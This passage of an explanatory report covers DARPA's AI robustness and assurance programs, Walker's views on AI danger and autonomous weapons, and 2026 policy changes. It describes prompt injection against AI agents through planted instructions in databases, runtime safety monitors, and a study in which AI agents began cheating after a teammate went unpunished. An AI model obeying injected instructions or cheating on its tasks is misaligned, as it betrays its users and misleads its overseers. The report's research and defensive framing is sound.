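DARPA set numerical goals for the defenses, measured mainly by the share of lost accuracy that a defense recovers. Suppose a classifier is right 90 percent of the time normally and 10 percent under attack, so the attack lowers its accuracy by 80 points. A defense that brings it back to 70 percent recovers 60 of those 80 points and scores 0.75. DARPA wanted scores above 0.3 in the first phase, 0.7 in the second and 0.95 in the third. In this example, the final goal would require the classifier to be right more than 86 percent of the time under attack.

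A second measure was the ratio of the accuracy recovered by the new defense to that recovered by an existing one. If the existing defense raises the same classifier from 10 to 30 percent, it recovers 20 points, while the new defense recovers 60, for a ratio of 3. The final goals were ratios of more than 3 for images and more than 100 for sound and video. The goal of 100 is less impressive than it seems, because a new defense can reach it only where the existing one recovers less than 1 percent of the lost accuracy.

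DARPA limited GARD in two ways that affect what its results could prove. The program did not test military systems or military data. It also relied on published attacks, and the defense teams could not use program funds to invent new ones, though the testers could adapt published attacks to new conditions. Good results would therefore not have shown how well the defenses would work against a capable enemy with an unpublished method.

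### GARD's tools and results

GARD's clearest products were testing tools. DARPA (2021) released Armory, a testbed that runs defenses against known attacks under repeatable conditions. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defenses that researchers started outside GARD and that the program expanded. DARPA also released a dataset for testing whether printed patches can fool object-detection systems. Google contributed a set of deliberately broken defenses so that researchers could practise finding faults.

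Bruce Draper, who managed GARD after Siegelmann, said in the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems* that the toolbox was for people who build AI systems and Armory was for people who test them, including systems their organization has bought. Draper was much more modest than Siegelmann about the goal. He did not think it possible "to come up with one defense that will be perfect forever", and expected attackers and defenders to keep responding to each other. The tools were meant to get each new defense to users quickly.

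GARD wound down in fiscal 2024. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that DARPA had passed some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office and requested no further money for 2025. Turek said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses", but he gave no scores, and a defense can be the best available while falling far short of the program's goal of recovering 95 percent of lost accuracy. DARPA's web page for the program, *GARD*, lists the tools but also gives no results against the numerical goals, so nobody outside the program can tell how close it came to meeting them.

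DARPA's next program on the subject suggests that the problem was far from solved. In March 2025 the agency announced SABER, a 24-month effort to build a team that attacks the military's own AI systems to find their weaknesses. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) noted that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with full control of the data and access to the AI's inner workings. SABER would test autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft under battlefield conditions. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". This supports Walker's claim only in part. AI systems are easy to trick in a laboratory, but they may be harder to trick when the vehicle is moving, the weather is bad and the attacker cannot examine the target.

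### Defenses in 2026

Recent results on images show that adversarial training helps, but a sizable share of attacks still succeed. *ARMOR++* (2026) tested attacks on software that detects fake images, without giving the attacker access to the target. After adversarial training, the strongest attack still succeeded 19.8 percent of the time, compared with 6.1 percent for a standard one, so testing only the standard attack would have made the system look about three times as safe as it was. Randomly resizing the images was a weaker defense, and the same two attacks succeeded 27.6 and 9.4 percent of the time. The researchers had not adjusted their attack to either defense, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

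Attackers can also deceive AI agents by hiding instructions in the emails, web pages and databases the agents read as they work, a method called prompt injection. *CausalArmor* (2026) tested a defense that tries to identify which parts of the input are driving the agent's actions. The attacker in the test could read the agent's conversation with its user and plant tailored instructions in a database. The defense reduced the success rate of these attacks from 89 percent to 4 percent against an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

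The defense reduced the agent's success rate on legitimate work only slightly, from 74 to 71 percent, while a rival defense that blocked almost as many attacks reduced it to 55 percent. These results are much better than one would expect from Walker's remarks, though they come from a single test. An attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success, so a 4 percent failure rate could still be too high for a weapon or a military network.

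### Assured Autonomy

Another DARPA program, Assured Autonomy, tried to make machines safe even when their learning software fails. Highnam told the Defense Writers Group in 2019 that a system should be able to identify the conditions in which it works well and monitor itself, because in a different setting "all bets are off".

One way to make a learning system safer is to put a simpler program in charge of it. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes monitors that watch for unsafe or unexpected behavior and switch to a safe alternative when they detect it. Engineers can try to prove mathematically that the monitors and the switch work correctly, which is much easier than proving anything about a large neural network. The learning system may still make mistakes, but the design should keep them from causing harm.

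DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reported on the first 18 months. In tests with Boeing, learning software taxied a small aircraft along an airfield. The aircraft steered around an obstacle when the monitors detected one, and if something obscured the camera, it stopped until it could safely continue. Other teams tested a military ground vehicle and an underwater vehicle that inspected equipment on the seafloor.

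Such a guarantee holds only under the conditions the engineers specified, and only if the monitor detects when those conditions no longer apply. It also requires a safe alternative, such as stopping, which a taxiing aircraft can do when its camera fails but an aircraft in flight cannot. Sandeep Neema, the program's manager, said that the technology needed to cover more hazards and handle changing surroundings better before anyone could use it outside tests.

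## Danger, weapons and rivalry: what Walker told Congress and the press

Walker worried about AI failing and said little about it escaping human control. In an interview with the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius on 6 December 2018, he called AI "a very fragile capability" and said its dangers did not keep him up at night. He thought general AI, able to do most kinds of mental work as well as people, was a long way off.

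### The dangers Walker feared

Walker did worry about biology. In 2017 he told a Harvard audience that his worries included "some man-made pathogen that we don't have resistance to", according to the Harvard Gazette's *Robots, exoskeletons, and invisible planes*. He named biology again at the House Armed Services Committee hearing of 14 March 2018, when a congressman asked which adversary technologies should concern the United States. DARPA already had a program, Safe Genes, to learn how gene editing works and how to reverse edits released into the wild, by accident or on purpose.

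Jason Matheny took a similar view of AI that month. He held Highnam's former job as director of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' equivalent of DARPA. In Nextgov's *This is Why the IARPA Director Doesn’t Worry About Self-Aware Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Matheny said he was much less worried about "Terminator" scenarios than about badly engineered programs that cause chaos.

James Langevin, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee, was more worried. At the March 2018 hearing he wanted to be sure that AI "doesn't get too far ahead of us that we can't control it". He cited a Facebook experiment in which, by his account, AI programs began talking to each other in a language nobody understood, and staff shut them down. Langevin moved on to defense strategy without asking Walker to comment, so Walker's view on losing control of AI is not in the hearing record.

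In 2018 it was fairly easy to separate an unreliable machine from one that acts on its own. Most learning systems labelled images or made predictions, and a wrong label does no harm until somebody acts on it. AI agents make the distinction harder, because an agent can take many steps before a person checks any of them. In Sumer Vaid's 2026 experiments, agents began cheating after a teammate got away with it. Walker would have recognized this as unreliability, but the failure was in the agents' actions rather than in a label that a person could reject. A growing share of reliability failures will therefore also be failures of control, though this is still far from a machine taking over.

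Walker's estimate of when general AI would arrive has held up less well than his concern about reliability. The system that produced the mathematical results of 2026 had much broader abilities than the systems he called fragile, so fragility is no longer a good reason to think general AI is far away.

### Who makes the lethal decision

A reporter at the Defense Writers Group (2018) asked Walker on 1 March 2018 what he would say to campaigners who wanted to ban autonomous weapons. Walker began by distinguishing "autonomy at rest" from "autonomy in motion". Autonomy at rest is software that helps people make decisions faster. His example was DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, in which programs found and fixed flaws in their own code and attacked flaws in other programs. Autonomy in motion covers robots and vehicles, such as Sea Hunter, an unmanned ship that DARPA developed and passed to the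 Navy. Sea Hunter could follow maritime navigation rules by itself.

Walker approved of both kinds. He said the difficulty came with the decision to use lethal force. He described Pentagon policy as "pretty clear" that no machine would be in charge of that decision, and said every four-star general he had heard on the subject agreed. He did not think the United States would ever change this. When the reporter asked whether the policy held the country back against Russia and China, Walker said it did not stifle innovation, but he was not sure those countries had the same policy.

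Walker had said at Harvard that a human should always make the lethal decision, and he repeated this to the Defense Writers Group in May 2019, adding that whether the human had to be on the platform was "still an open question". The question matters for an uncrewed ship like Sea Hunter, which by then had sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back. A person would have to approve an attack over a communications link, which an enemy might jam. He pointed out that the ship had many uses that did not involve weapons, such as dealing with mines.

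Walker made the policy sound stricter than it was. The Pentagon's rule, Directive 3000.09, does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The version in force from January 2023, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), kept the central requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

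Suppose a commander sends a weapon into an area for two hours, set to destroy any radar it detects. The commander has used judgment about the place, the time and the type of target, but the weapon selects the particular radar. This could satisfy the directive, but it fits Walker's principle only if releasing the weapon counts as the lethal decision, and he never said whether it did.

The difference between a semi-autonomous and a fully autonomous weapon can also depend on rules alone. In his written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, Walker described the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which DARPA developed with the Navy's research office, as a "semi-autonomous capability". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous.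 For those weapons, a new policy could remove the human from the decision without changing the hardware.

Even autonomy at rest, which Walker thought the easier case, has become contentious. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software-driven "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Walker wanted AI to help soldiers decide more quickly. But if software proposes targets faster than a person can examine them, the person may approve whatever it proposes, making the lethal decision in name only.

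Walker wanted DARPA to do more on the ethics of AI, though he admitted that it was only starting to "dip our toe in that water". DARPA's 2019 AI Colloquium, which brought together its AI researchers, included a two-hour panel on ethics led by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy. Another panelist was probably Paul Scharre, who writes on autonomous weapons, although the transcript gives the name as "Paul Sherry". Walker called the session "one of the hits of the Colloquium". DARPA's biology office already had a standing panel on ethics, law and scientific integrity for all its programs, but Highnam said that the agency had not yet set up an equivalent for AI.

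### The rule on autonomous weapons in 2026

The consensus that Walker described came under pressure in 2026. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Those limits were stricter than the Pentagon wanted, whereas in 2018 Walker had pointed to the Pentagon's own policy as the safeguard. In February and March the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic, which the Arms Control Association called unprecedented.

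On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed schedule for revision. Regular reviews could keep the directive up to date with the technology, but they also make it easier for each administration to loosen it.

A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision. He asked how the Pentagon would protect soldiers and allies if the new rule sped up the fielding of weapons, shortened testing or limited human judgment over the use of force. Walker had made a similar point about testing in 2019, when he said that testing an autonomous system as thoroughly as ordinary hardware would take "almost an infinite number" of test points. That difficulty was one reason for the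 Assured Autonomy program.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the update was due by early September. It was still pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the wording in force in December 2026 may differ from the 2023 text.

On 30 September, Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth had announced a command to bring together and strengthen military drone operations. Vincent (2026) described a follow-up memo two months later in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The new command does not change who may decide to kill, but it makes that question more urgent because the directive will govern far more weapons than it did when Walker praised it.

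### Walker's testimony

Walker gave his fullest public testimony on AI at the House hearing of March 2018, six months before he announced AI Next. AI took up only three paragraphs of his written statement, after sections on electronics and gene editing. In the statement, he credited DARPA with "deftly separating science from science fiction" in AI.

Elise Stefanik, the Republican who chaired the subcommittee, asked Walker about DARPA's AI research and about any worrying uses of AI by adversaries. For the research, he pointed to Explainable AI and lifelong learning. He then said that adversaries "as well as others" could use AI to manipulate images and videos, and that DARPA was using AI to detect the tampering. He did not mention autonomous weapons in his answer about adversaries. The detection program was MediFor, short for Media Forensics, though it appears as "Metaphor" in the official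 transcript.

MediFor was one of the clearest cases where DARPA and the technology companies shared an interest. Highnam told the Defense Writers Group in 2019 that it dealt with forged images, speech and video, and that it was of "huge interest" to Google. Google had data and experience, while DARPA had research teams at many universities. But forgery detectors, like the defenses in GARD, face opponents who can adapt, as the *ARMOR++* attacks on fake-image detectors showed.

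Stefanik also told the hearing that she would soon introduce a bill on how the government should organize its work on AI. Congress created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defense act for 2019.

Walker had testified to the Senate defense appropriations subcommittee the year before, on 3 May 2017, alongside Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work and William Roper, who ran the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office (Pellerin, 2017, *Work*). Walker's statement was about how DARPA innovates (Walker, 2017, *Defense Innovation and Research*).

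Cronk's report on the March 2019 Senate hearing wrongly named Walker as a witness and attributed long quotations to him. The official record, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021), lists Highnam as DARPA's witness and prints the same remarks under his name. It was therefore Highnam who said "It's a great time to be at DARPA" and described AI as changing computers "from tools to partners".

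Walker seems to have given no public testimony in 2019. A House subcommittee held its annual hearing on defense research on 28 March, and the four witnesses in the open session were Michael Griffin, Walker's boss, and the acquisition chiefs of the Army, Navy and Air Force. The House Armed Services Committee's *Fiscal Year 2020 Budget Request for Department of Defense Science and Technology* (2020) shows that DARPA was to take part in a classified session afterwards, where Walker may have spoken.

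### China

At the March 2018 press session, a reporter asked Walker which technologies the United States was falling behind in. He chose biology, citing China's investment in DNA sequencing and its large genetic database. On AI, he said that "at least right now, we're not falling behind".

Another reporter then brought up a chief executive who was telling audiences that China was far ahead. The transcript is missing the name, but Roll Call's *DARPA Chief Touts Artificial Intelligence Efforts* contrasted Walker's answer with warnings from Eric Schmidt, whom it wrongly described as the chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Schmidt had said that China, which aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, could soon overtake the United States.

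Walker replied that he did not know exactly what the executive had said. He cited DARPA's long history in AI, its heavy investment in the third wave, and its use of machine learning for sharing the radio spectrum and for electronic warfare. He said he would put the country's AI efforts "up against anybody at this point", though he agreed that a national approach to AI would make sense.

This was a claim about American effort more than a comparison with China. In the same session, Walker said that China was pulling ahead in hypersonic test facilities by a factor of two or three and investing about $150 billion in electronics, but he gave no Chinese figure for AI. That he admitted weakness in hypersonics makes his confidence about AI more credible, but he offered reporters little evidence for it.

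Nine months later Lisa Porter, Griffin's deputy, sounded more worried. She told a House subcommittee on 11 December 2018 that the United States was "in danger of losing" its leadership in AI to China, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Stefanik, who chaired the hearing, later recalled that Porter had credited 40 years of Pentagon funding for basic research with preserving "a slight lead". So Porter agreed with Walker that the United States was still ahead, but she was warning about the trend while he was describing the present.

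At the March 2018 House hearing, Rear Admiral David Hahn, the Navy's research chief, said that China was interested in every technology that interested the United States and drew on much of its open research. It bothered him that China had "no structural impediments" to moving an invention from a university or company into its military. If Hahn was right, the United States could lead in research and still fall behind in putting new technology to military use, and DARPA could do little about that by funding more research.

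### DARPA and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

The Pentagon created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in June 2018 to put AI into use more quickly. The Pentagon also needed someone to coordinate its AI work. Mary Miller, a senior Pentagon research official, had told the House in March 2018 that more than 40 defense organizations were joining weekly AI meetings, typically with over 150 people. The breadth of their projects had surprised her office.

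The defense AI strategy of February 2019 made JAIC its focal point. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, JAIC's director, told senators the following month that the center ran large projects that cut across the armed services and provided shared tools and software libraries for smaller projects led by individual parts of the Pentagon. The first two large projects were predicting when Black Hawk helicopters would need maintenance and helping with disasters such as wildfires and hurricanes. JAIC was planning a third, on operations against major military rivals.

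DARPA worked on a longer timescale than JAIC, and Walker agreed at the House hearing that it was still the part of the Pentagon that looked 10 to 30 years ahead. JAIC reported to the chief information officer, and DARPA to Griffin. DARPA worked on problems such as how to explain a neural network's answers, while JAIC worked on tasks such as getting a working maintenance predictor to helicopter crews.

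The division was never complete, because AI Next also included programs that applied existing AI, and Porter described getting "things out there rapidly" as one of its key thrusts. But DARPA's projects normally end with a demonstration, and another organization has to buy, maintain and update the result. This is especially hard for machine learning. Highnam compared using a system outside the conditions it was trained for to prescribing a drug for an unapproved use, and said that engineers had yet to work out how to monitor and retrain such systems in service. JAIC therefore faced a technical problem as well as an administrative one.

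### After DARPA

There is little public record of Walker's views on AI after he joined Lockheed Martin, or of any later advisory work on the subject. He already knew the company from his time at DARPA. It makes the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, and he listed it in his 2018 testimony among the corporate partners in DARPA's university research on microelectronics.
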